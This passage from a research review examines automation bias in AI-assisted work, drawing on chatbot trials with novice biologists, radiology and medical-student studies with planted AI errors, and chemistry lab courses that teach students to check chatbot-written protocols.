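One participant's notes show how a novice can catch an error by comparing answers from different chatbots. Claude's answer was that water could be used in a procedure, while Gemini's included a reason why water might make the cells come loose. The participant then looked for outside sources to settle the matter. Noticing a contradiction takes no knowledge of biology, so this is a good method for beginners, but it fails when the models give the same wrong answer.

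Participants were also overconfident, with or without chatbots. When they said they were 100% sure, those with chatbots were right about 45% of the time and those in the control group about 35%. Chatbots made people's confidence slightly more accurate, but a supervisor would still learn little from a beginner's assurance that a protocol was fine.

In this study, novices who deferred more to the chatbots tended to do better. This makes sense when the model is much more accurate than the person. Someone who would be right 5% of the time without the model will usually make its answer worse by changing it. But if the same person accepts everything in a protocol they are supposed to check, any dangerous mistake in it will reach the bench, even though the protocol may well be better than one they would have written.

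A trusted written source may help beginners more than a chatbot does. In one long virology design task, everyone received a published paper that described the method. Novices scored 58.2% without chatbots and 53.4% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect the paper had already supplied most of what participants needed. The instructions accidentally omitted part of the task, so this result needs repeating. Still, a student could check a chatbot's protocol for omissions by comparing it with a reliable published one.

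*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares these results with the Active Site trial and suggests that chatbots may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This fits the headline figures, but the notebooks complicate it. Choosing the right pieces of DNA was also digital analysis, and around half of the participants who got that far chose the wrong pieces or the wrong method. Both studies used models of the same generation. A computer-based step inside a long laboratory project may be harder to get right than a self-contained test question, perhaps because the beginner has to realize that there is a question to ask.

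### Beginners who followed an AI system's plan

Some beginners have also followed an AI system's plan and succeeded on the first attempt. *CRISPR-GPT for Agentic Automation of Gene-Editing Experiments* (Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes junior researchers, new to gene editing, who used an AI system to plan experiments on human cancer cells. They switched off four genes in lung cancer cells and activated two in melanoma cells.

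These researchers probably met few serious errors. Gene-editing experts had designed the system's standard workflows, so they had done much of the checking before any beginner used it. Junior researchers also usually know how to handle cells and whom to ask when something looks odd. Hong and colleagues cite the work as an example of AI helping trained researchers, in contrast to their own participants. The successes show that the plans were good enough and that these people could carry them out. Testing whether they could also catch mistakes would require giving them a plan with a planted error.

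In LabOS, which Cong and colleagues introduced in 2025, the user wears smart glasses while an AI system watches the work, gives guidance and points out departures from the procedure. This could prevent many of the slips that beginners make with their hands. But here the machine checks the person, and its checks can only be as good as the protocol it follows. If the protocol for the enzyme assay says to wait 30 minutes, a system like this might warn the student who reads the color sooner, even though the earlier reading would be better.

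### Newer models

The chatbots in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. If so, a repeat of the trial would probably show a larger benefit. Beginners would start with better plans but would be no better at checking them, so people could easily mistake a higher success rate for greater skill.

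No completed bench trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The nearest is a written exercise in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They had no other source to compare with the model's answers. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable one would need. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but there were few participants and one extreme result, and nobody tried out the plans. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

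## Medical experiments on wrong AI advice and experience

Medical researchers have given people of different seniority the same wrong AI advice and compared how many followed it. Nobody appears to have done this with laboratory protocols, and AutoLabs included only one expert. The best evidence on how far experience protects people from AI errors therefore comes from medicine, although reading a scan is a different task from checking a protocol.

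### Radiologists and a simulated AI system

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and give each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had supplied the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

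| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. These radiologists got between five and six of the 12 cases with wrong AI suggestions right, while the inexperienced ones got two or three. When the suggestions were right, the three groups' scores were within three percentage points. A hospital with a fairly accurate system might therefore never notice that its senior readers were better at resisting errors. A laboratory whose chatbot usually writes sound protocols could likewise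 underestimate what its senior staff contribute.

The percentages don't carry over directly to a clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. It is unclear which way this affected the results, since frequent errors could also have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced.

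The radiologists also never read the images unaided, so they might have misjudged some of the 12 even without the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who could see a wrong AI diagnosis made the same first diagnosis themselves in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI's diagnosis was hidden from them, they still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. Doctors and software can be misled by the same symptoms, so a count of people who "followed" wrong advice includes some who would have made the mistake alone.

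### How far experience protects

In another imaging study, incorrect software marks did not sway the most experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers, who looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans with and without software that sometimes marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these harmless cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

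The results may differ from those of the mammogram study because the aneurysm software marked a spot that a reader could examine. A BI-RADS category is an overall conclusion, and checking it means reading the whole image again. But 30 readings per group are too few to show that senior readers are immune to wrong AI advice.

Other studies have mostly had similar results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. Orson Xu and colleagues published the largest recent comparison in August 2026. Nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia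 DBMI, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21% when the tool gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students, who had studied medicine but hardly practiced it, deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced doctors did.

Of the medical results, that last one comes closest to separating book knowledge from practice. A student who has passed a biochemistry course differs in the same way from someone who has run the enzyme assay many times. The result suggests that coursework alone gives limited protection against wrong AI advice. But even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

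Some clinicians also accept advice they doubt. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. This looks like the deference that is hard to observe in students, and it may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment that attributed the same wrong advice to an AI system for some physicians and to a human expert for others. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. A trainee who accepts a chatbot's 30-minute wait might well have accepted it from a senior colleague.

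### Medical students

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and did not change for 94. The weakest students gained most, but they also had the most room to improve.

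Students whose answers got better and students whose answers got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did. They apparently knew it had changed their minds but not whether the change was an improvement. However, the researchers did not plant errors. They also had no comparison group that reconsidered the case without a chatbot, so some students may have changed their rankings simply because they thought about the case twice.

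*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 111 students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions. A third of them saw no explanations, a third saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw plausible but deliberately misleading ones. Students got 21% of the questions right without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones, according to Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*. Average confidence on a three-point scale was 1.42 without explanations and about 1.9 with explanations of either kind.

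The misleading explanations clearly steered people. Of the wrong answers in that group, 70% were the option that the explanation promoted, so the students chose that option about 64% of the time overall, compared with about 20% without explanations.

Teng and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. That conclusion is less secure, because the students often followed wrong explanations but, oddly, gained almost nothing from correct ones. The questions were also extremely hard for them. If each question had five options, guessing would have given a score of about 20%. The trial is therefore most useful as evidence about people who can't judge an answer at all, such as a first-year student checking the waiting time in an unfamiliar assay.

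### Training and warnings

AI errors can still mislead physicians who have been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

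NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3% for the physicians with flawed recommendations and 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If those scores cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

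As Sánchez notes, the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. It also compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap between the groups came from correct advice helping the control group.

Warnings are a cheaper safeguard than training, but some people worry that they lead learners to reject correct advice. The systematic review *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education* (Chen, Yang and Zhu, 2026) concludes that explicit warnings have occasionally had this effect, but the trial it cites for this claim found no effect of the warning.

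*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial in which 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases. The students then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half of them also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. With or without the notice, they gave the advice less weight than people in earlier research on advice-taking had given to other advisers. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so a student who kept the original diagnosis was not rejecting a correct answer. The result is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the notice in either direction.

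*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three classification experiments in which warnings helped somewhat. In the first two, people who had read about the AI's errors made fewer mistakes and followed its biased recommendations less. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while using the AI, but they copied its bias less when they later worked alone.

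More specific warnings may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to groups. The physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating from three other language models and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

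A laboratory could easily copy the traffic light by having other models rate each step of a protocol, but it would probably work less well than in the trial. The researchers had added the errors themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. In a laboratory, the errors would come from a model, and models trained on similar texts may all rate the same mistaken 30-minute wait as correct.

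### Rejecting good advice

There is better evidence that experienced people reject good advice even without a warning. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors assessed Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI agreed with it, while non-experts were more likely to correct a mistake when the AI was right.

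Sánchez also describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians using GPT-4 may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

A low rate of following bad advice therefore does not show good judgment unless the rate of rejecting good advice is also low. The mammogram study is reassuring on this point, because the very experienced radiologists resisted more of the wrong suggestions than the others did and performed no worse when the suggestions were right.

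### Skill loss after routine use

Experts may also become worse at working without AI once they are used to it. The main evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews in detail. Four endoscopy centers in Poland introduced software that points out adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) during colonoscopies. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

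The drop is large enough that chance probably doesn't explain it, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But nobody assigned the procedures at random, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after it became available may have differed from earlier patients. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. Sánchez calls the finding a signal, which seems right.

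In a separate randomized trial, using the software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of unaided skill matters mainly when the software is absent or wrong.

A chemist who has stopped planning experiments from scratch may do well when the chatbot's protocols are right but be slower to notice when they are wrong. Nobody appears to have measured this in a laboratory. The possibility is still a reason to ask how recently a checker has done the work, as well as for how many years.

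### What a laboratory checker can do that a radiologist can't

A radiologist can't look up the right category for a particular mammogram, but someone checking a protocol can recalculate the acid volume, compare the steps with a published method or read the supplier's instructions. These checks should make errors easier to catch, provided that the checker does them and the source settles the question.

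*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows how a source can mislead. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 cases the AI contradicted a physician who had been right.

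When physicians judged that none of the citations supported the AI's wrong answer, 23 of 25 kept their own correct answer. When they thought at least one citation supported it, only eight of 23 did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support in the citations. Even so, a reference under a protocol step is a weak safeguard if the chatbot chose it. A source the checker finds independently is probably safer, though the study did not test this.

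Laboratories can also test a protocol in a pilot. A student could try the enzyme assay on one cheap sample, read the color every few minutes and discover the fading before using anything valuable. Radiologists rarely find out so quickly whether advice was right. A pilot helps less when the result is ambiguous, as it was for the beginners who kept repeating faulty DNA plans. It is also an unsafe way to learn that acid should be added to water, rather than water to acid.

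A slower pace should also help scientists catch errors. Radiologists in screening programs read one similar image after another, and Dratsch has suggested that such repetitive work encourages automation bias. A scientist usually has a single protocol to check and can spend an afternoon on it. Some may still not take the time, especially science students who see no need to check a chatbot's explanations.

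### What makes protocols harder to check

Each mammogram needed one overall judgment, but a protocol may have 20 steps and several errors. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions 45.5% of the time. If a protocol had three errors and a checker caught each one independently at that rate, the chance of catching all three would be about 9%. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate of 19.8%, it would be under 1%. Nobody knows the true rates for protocols, and arithmetic errors should be much easier to catch than these rates suggest.

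Missing steps are a particular problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and contained an unusually high number of AI errors, but it included unaided readings, so difficult images alone can't explain the drop. Readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark to mean that nothing was there. A student could similarly assume that a protocol with no safety warning describes a safe procedure.

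Radiologists also do much the same task every day, while laboratory methods vary widely. Scientists may therefore get the protection that seniority gave the radiologists only for procedures they have run themselves.

Finally, a person who asks a chatbot for a protocol nearly always sees its answer first. In the study by Xu and colleagues, seeing the AI's answer first made even physicians defer to it more. Radiologists can read an image before they turn on the software. Similarly, a chatbot user could write down the protocol's main steps, amounts and times before asking, but this takes up some of the time the chatbot was supposed to save, and a novice may not be able to do it.

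## How laboratory courses have changed

Most pre-labs treat the procedure as correct. In *A snapshot of UK pre-lab practices and instructor perceptions*, Navarro, Arenas and colleagues (2025) surveyed laboratory instructors and found that preparation usually meant reading the manual, watching a video and answering questions. A student can do all three well without asking whether a step is wrong. That is reasonable when an experienced instructor wrote the manual and earlier classes have tested it, but neither is true of a chatbot's protocol.

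Some instructors now have students plan experiments with AI, criticize its output or test it, while others have restricted its use. Few have measured whether students became better at finding errors. The best controlled evidence that such practice helps comes from a course in report writing, where it led students to find about one more error out of every twelve.

### Planning experiments with AI

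At Hong Kong Baptist University, students in an upper-level analytical chemistry course used AI to design laboratory manuals for testing real-world samples, then carried out the experiments. According to *Supporting Undergraduate Students' Learning in Practical Chemistry Courses through AI-Supported Experimental Design*, independent testing and certification professionals also reviewed the manuals for accuracy. They probably count as experts, since people in their profession run similar analyses. It is unclear whether they approved the manuals before the students used them. A later review could still improve the manuals, but it would be too late to protect those students from errors.

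In an earlier description of the project, *Enhancing Students' Research Capabilities in Chemistry Laboratory Courses With AI-Supported Experimental Design* (2024), students would run the experiments to find out whether the manual they had written with ChatGPT was reliable. This can expose a method that plainly fails. But a student who gets a plausible but wrong figure for the vitamin C in a juice may take it as proof that the manual works. A missing safety instruction also needs to be found before the experiment.

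In the university's surveys and focus groups, students and staff said the course had improved students' confidence, critical thinking and experimental design. They may be right, but confidence is a poor measure of accuracy here, because the novices in the computer-based biology study were right less than half the time when they said they were certain.

WUR Education Support's *AI chatbots for Experimental Designs* describes the use of chatbots in Advanced Food Chemistry, a master's course with 93 students at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. Students could choose whether to use chatbots to plan their experiments. The instructors hoped for more complete designs, including blanks (runs without the substance under study) and controls that students might not have thought of. An opening lecture recommended Perplexity, a chatbot that provides sources, and gave examples of good prompts,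 such as asking how to test the effect of acidity and temperature on an enzyme that modifies pectin. Students could use AI as one source among several for pre-lab work, but not for writing reports.

In the end-of-course survey, 54% of respondents said they had used a chatbot, and on average they rated its usefulness for experimental design 3.3 out of 5. The survey also included a question on whether students trusted the output, but the published account doesn't include their answers. It also doesn't compare the number of blanks and controls in designs made with and without AI, which would have tested the instructors' hope directly. Students worked late into the night much less often than the year before, but the course had changed in other ways too.

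The Wageningen account mentions no approval step between the design and the bench. Teaching staff may well have reviewed the designs, but another course that copied the published description would not have that safeguard. The account is better on warnings, recommending that instructors show students an example of a chatbot making something up as well as telling them to be careful. This fits the medical trials, in which a general notice made no measurable difference but more specific warnings seemed to help.

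*AI-Assisted Design of Polymerase Chain Reaction Primers* (Slaten, Bleess and Bruner, 2025) describes an in-class exercise of about an hour in a genetics course at the University of Texas at Austin. The polymerase chain reaction copies a chosen stretch of DNA, and primers are the short pieces of DNA that mark where the copying starts. Students first asked a chatbot to design the primers, and only one of 150 ended up with a usable set. They then asked the chatbot to guide them through the websites that specialists use for this task, and nearly all designed primers that met the laboratory's criteria.

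The chatbots had mostly failed at finding the reverse complement, which is the opposite DNA strand's sequence read backward. For example, the reverse complement of ATGCCG is CGGCAT. The chatbots often added or dropped letters. A student with no laboratory experience can find this mistake by checking letter by letter. The websites probably account for most of the improvement, because they did the step that the chatbots got wrong. Students had also had some practice by the second exercise.

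The students checked both sets of primers against a list of criteria before deciding whether they were fit for the laboratory. Slaten and colleagues report how many primers were usable but not how many students judged theirs correctly, so we don't know how often students caught the faulty ones. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, and a lesson that depends on a chatbot's natural mistakes can stop working when the chatbot improves. Software updates had already changed the instructors' results considerably within a couple of months, and they recommend retesting the exercise a few days before class.

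### Finding faults in AI text

Felicia Vulcu, who teaches biochemistry at McMaster University in Canada, avoids this problem by having ChatGPT write faulty text on purpose. Students in her laboratory course Inquiry in Biochemical Techniques must write a Purpose statement for each experiment, explaining why they are doing it and what they need to consider. Before writing their first one, they critique and then rewrite an AI-generated example with wrong experimental details, poor terminology, missing reasons and incomplete attention to safety.

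This prepares students well for checking a protocol, because they have to look for what is missing as well as what is wrong. But it is easier than checking a protocol, because a Purpose statement has no long sequence of steps in which an early omission can ruin a later one, and because the students know that the text is faulty.

In another of Vulcu's courses, on scientific communication, students correct a fictitious article about antimicrobial resistance. Teaching assistants grade how well the students check facts and references and whether their corrections are accurate. To prepare the article, Vulcu did several hours of research and then wrote detailed prompts specifying which problems to include. She has not yet formally evaluated either activity and is developing surveys, partly to learn whether students become more confident at identifying problems. The graded corrections could be more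 informative because they would show which planted errors each student found and fixed.

*Assignment Promoting Use of Generative AI as an Active Learning Tool* (2026) describes a similar exercise for first-year general chemistry, which aims to discourage over-reliance on AI by having students judge its answers to advanced questions. The chatbot is more likely to get advanced questions wrong, but first-year students are also less likely to notice. The physics students in Göttingen had this difficulty with an unfamiliar question about fluids. Such an assignment therefore mainly gives beginners practice in looking things up.

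Even when a check requires little subject knowledge, many students don't complete it. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes two chemistry courses in which students wrote essays with AI and had to verify every reference the AI suggested. A librarian had warned them about false references and taught them how to check. Of 456 AI-generated references, 47% had at least one fabricated element, typically the year, issue or volume. Only 58% of the references that students could confirm as real were relevant to the essay.

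Fabricated references still appeared in 49% of the students' reports. These students had a warning, instructions and a way to check, so lack of chemical knowledge can't be the main explanation. Checking often took more than an hour, and some students may have run out of time or patience. The library recommends checkpoints that let instructors see and grade the verification.

### Adding AI to an established experiment

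St. Bonaventure University in New York State added AI to a first-year chemistry experiment that many universities already use. In the experiment, a cobalt chloride solution turns from pink to blue as it warms, because one cobalt compound changes into another. Students measure the color at several temperatures and calculate how far the reaction goes and how much heat it absorbs. They use ChatGPT only to analyze the data and answer questions, so its errors can't affect what they do at the bench.

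*Exploring generative AI application in general chemistry* describes a laboratory course in which students do each analysis alone and then repeat it with AI. They reflect on how far they trust the AI's solution before giving a final answer. Instructors grade only the final answer for accuracy, and they help with the analysis only after a student has clearly attempted it both alone and with AI.

The experiment gives students a way to catch some errors from what they saw. The equilibrium constant is

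K = [CoCl₄²⁻] ÷ ([Co(H₂O)₆²⁺] × [Cl⁻]⁴)

where the brackets stand for concentrations and CoCl₄²⁻ is the blue compound. Suppose a chatbot turned this ratio upside down. The calculation would then show that the change from pink to blue gives off heat, when the student had just watched heating turn the solution blue. A student who understood the connection would know that something was wrong without finding the mistake in the algebra.

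In *Revisiting a Common Cobalt Chloride Equilibrium Experiment with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Mulvey, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) report that AI did not appear to harm students' performance, although it struggled with some tasks. They conclude from the students' answers, chat logs and discussions with instructors that students were "resilient" to incorrect output. That is encouraging, but the analysis was descriptive, and students who reached the right answer after talking to an instructor might not have caught the error alone.

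The order of the steps is probably the most useful part of the design, because it lets an instructor see who deferred to the chatbot. The order also has some experimental support. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomized experiment in which trainee teachers were less easily misled by an AI's advice if they made their own judgment first. They were answering multiple-choice questions about classroom situations, so the benefit could be smaller for a student who can't yet plan an experiment alone.

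Students can also check a chatbot's output against laboratory measurements. In the course described in *Spiral Integration of Organic Synthesis and Instrumental Characterization Using Ferrocenyl Chalcones*, students have a chatbot predict the spectra of compounds (patterns that help identify them) and compare the predictions with their own results. A mismatch doesn't show which is wrong, since the student's sample may be impure, but it gives the student a specific question to investigate.

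*How AI Helped My Students Understand Procedures and Summarize Information* (O'Reilly, 2025) describes an inorganic synthesis laboratory course at Butler University in Indiana in which students use AI before the experiment. O'Reilly used to ask students to find a published procedure similar to the one they were about to follow, but many skimmed the paper and some just rewrote its experimental section. She now has them ask AI how chemists generally use a Grignard reagent, a common ingredient for building larger molecules, and hand in a summary before the laboratory session. She judged the AI's general procedure accurate and thought that students arrived with a better understanding of the steps.

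If she is right, the exercise should also help students notice omissions. Someone who knows that water destroys Grignard reagents may notice that a protocol never mentions dry glassware, while someone who has only followed a list of steps has less reason to.

O'Reilly's students also use AI to turn safety data sheets into short hazard statements, which they hand in. Few of her students used to read these sheets, which manufacturers write in 16 sections. After the assignment, students began asking AI for hazard summaries on their own. Reading a short summary is better than ignoring the full sheet, but students can't tell from the summary whether the chatbot left out a hazard. The data sheet is one of the best independent sources for checking a protocol, and students lose that check if they stop opening it. O'Reilly's evidence is her own impression of the class, and she did not measure any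 outcomes.

### Testing a chatbot on a known case

Chemists check a balance with a known weight before they trust it. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, applies the same idea to chatbots. A student takes a set of laboratory results that an instructor has verified and makes a copy with one fact changed. The student gives each version to the chatbot in a separate conversation, so that one can't influence the other, and sends the same three messages:

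1. The first asks for a routine calculation and evaluation of the results.
2. The second asks whether the chatbot is sure, because a teaching assistant has said that something is wrong.
3. The third asks it to go through the data line by line and point out anything impossible or inconsistent.

The altered version shows whether the chatbot catches an error without a hint, and the verified version shows whether it invents problems in sound work. The second message adds pressure but no scientific information.

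Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, tried this herself in July 2026 with the free version of ChatGPT. The verified case was a synthesis of adipic acid from cyclohexene and hydrogen peroxide. A perfect reaction starting with 2.75 mL of cyclohexene would produce 3.97 g of adipic acid. The case gave a product mass of 2.20 g, a yield of 55.5%. She then tested five altered versions.

| Altered fact | Why it is wrong | First caught |
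|---|---|---|
| Product weighs 4.80 g | The yield would be 121% | First reply |
| "Pure" product melts at 133–134 °C | Adipic acid melts about 18 °C higher | First reply |
| Infrared signal at 3400 cm⁻¹ assigned to a carbon–oxygen double bond | Signals there come from oxygen–hydrogen bonds | First reply |
| About one unit of peroxide per unit of cyclohexene | The reaction needs four | Second reply |
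| 2.75 L of cyclohexene | It is a thousand times too much | Second reply |

ChatGPT caught three of the five errors at first and all five after the second message. It found nothing new when asked to check line by line. The two errors it missed at first were wrong amounts of a starting material, the kind of error most likely to appear in a protocol. The other three were in the results, so a person checking a protocol before the experiment would never see them.

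The volume error shows how a chatbot can do a sensible calculation with an absurd number. ChatGPT used 2.75 L of cyclohexene, determined that the 12 mL of peroxide would run out first, and calculated a yield of 51.2%. After the second message, it identified the unit error but still treated the peroxide as the limiting reagent and kept the 51.2%. With 2.75 mL, the cyclohexene runs out first and the yield is 55.5%. A student who saw that ChatGPT had found the error might well have trusted its revised answer.

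When told that something was wrong with the verified case, ChatGPT kept its correct calculation but raised some speculative doubts. In the third reply, it called the melting point "almost too good" for the yield, although a chemist can recover a modest amount of a very pure product. Asking a chatbot to check again may therefore produce false alarms as well as find real errors.

Lavinda ran each version only once, with one chemical reaction and an unidentified model, and graded the replies herself knowing which facts she had changed. Some of her altered versions changed more than one thing, which would break her own rules for future tests. The second message both asked the model to reconsider and appealed to authority, so either could have prompted the corrections. She presents the pilot as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of how often ChatGPT misses errors.

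The pilot includes no results from students. In Lavinda's plan for organic chemistry, students create the altered case, classify the chatbot's replies and redo the arithmetic. This should teach them not to treat a chatbot's approval as proof, but it gives them less practice in finding errors, because they already know where the error is. An instructor could fix this by having students exchange cases before running the test, so that each has to find a classmate's planted error.

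In spring 2026, students in Lavinda's introductory course for future health professionals did a companion exercise. They asked a chatbot seven increasingly demanding questions about carrageenan, a food additive, and then checked whether each reference in its answers existed and supported the claim. Lavinda doesn't report how well they did.

### Restricting AI or keeping it to course materials

Some instructors would rather have beginners avoid chatbots. An instructor of second-year organic chemistry laboratories at the University of Waterloo in Canada discourages their use and discusses syllabus wording that prohibits it, mainly because students at this level are still learning fundamentals such as connecting lectures with what they see in the laboratory and recognizing when their own work isn't good enough. The instructor also worries that students won't recognize wrong output.

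The instructor imagines a chatbot giving advice on thin-layer chromatography, which separates compounds on a coated plate. The chatbot says that it matters how well the compounds dissolve and how far they travel up the plate. A second-year student would have little reason to ask for more, but the answer omits the problems with compounds that evaporate and the limits of the ultraviolet light the class uses to see the spots. Ordinary websites can mislead students in the same way, so the instructor recommends starting with the laboratory manual and lecture notes.

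The instructor's other objections concern bias, the treatment of workers who label training data, and the energy and water that AI uses. These objections would apply even if every protocol AI wrote were correct. The course has no reported outcomes to show whether students who avoid chatbots in their second year become better at judging them later.

Other departments let students use a chatbot but limit what it draws on. Maher, Bouchard and Shen (2026) argue in *Advancing Lab-Based Guidance Using an AI-Driven Virtual Assistant* that general chatbots can mislead chemical engineering students at Imperial College London because the chatbots don't have access to the data, plots and objectives of a particular experiment. One instructor may also have to support more than 80 students running different experiments.

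Majumder, Schweisinger and colleagues tested a chatbot in a second-year mechanical engineering laboratory at Clemson University in spring 2026 (*Design and Implementation of an AI Chatbot*). It could not search the web and answered only from the manual, slides, video transcripts and report templates. It refused to write reports and referred students to staff for questions about safety, equipment or whether an experiment was valid. Laboratory assistants and instructors tested it before the students did.

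The chatbot was available to 40 students who were learning to calibrate two distance sensors. Their reports averaged 3.9 out of 5, the same as the average for 242 students in other sections. The study provides little evidence about the chatbot's effect, because the 40 students had only 24 conversations with it in the first week and the two pilot sections averaged 3.7 and 4.1. Report grades also wouldn't show whether students had noticed any wrong answers.

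Students can be unsure how much authority a chatbot has even when they know they must check its answers. Tuveri and Riggio (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education Laboratory Learning*, studied an optional AI tutor in a master's astrophysics laboratory at the University of Cagliari in Italy. Students had to plan telescope observations of a star whose brightness varies, choosing filters and exposure times that would give a clear signal without overloading the detector. Five of the seven students used the tutor. Its designers intended it to comment on plans but not to certify them as correct, and students knew that they were responsible for checking its answers. Tuveri and Riggio nevertheless list "unstable authority" among the tutor's five main roles. They did not measure learning.

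*Clinical assessment meets laboratory science* (Mann, Tosi and Tree, 2026) describes how Brunel University of London replaced a written microscopy assessment for first-year biomedical students because AI could do too much of it. Each student now spends 15 minutes operating a microscope, identifying specimens and explaining laboratory methods to two examiners, who take another five minutes to agree on a grade and complete the feedback. Grades for 280 students in the new format did not differ significantly from those of 429 students in the old one.

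Similar grades don't show that the two formats measure the same abilities. But the conversation would be a good time to hand a student a faulty protocol and ask what is wrong with it, because the examiners could hear the student's reasoning and no chatbot could help. The main obstacle is staff time. If two examiners each spend 20 minutes per student, a class of 140 takes more than 90 hours in total.

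### Evidence that practice improves error-finding

Reports on these courses mostly contain information useful to an instructor who wants to copy them, with little evidence of whether students learned to catch errors.

| Evidence | Courses | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor's impressions | Butler | Whether the AI's summaries had errors that students missed |
| Surveys and focus groups | Hong Kong Baptist, Wageningen | Whether students who liked the approach found more errors |
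| Answers and chat logs | St. Bonaventure | How many errors students would have caught without an instructor |
| Quality of the finished work | Texas, Michigan | Whether the teaching changed how well students checked |
| Grades | Clemson, Brunel | Whether higher grades go with better checking |

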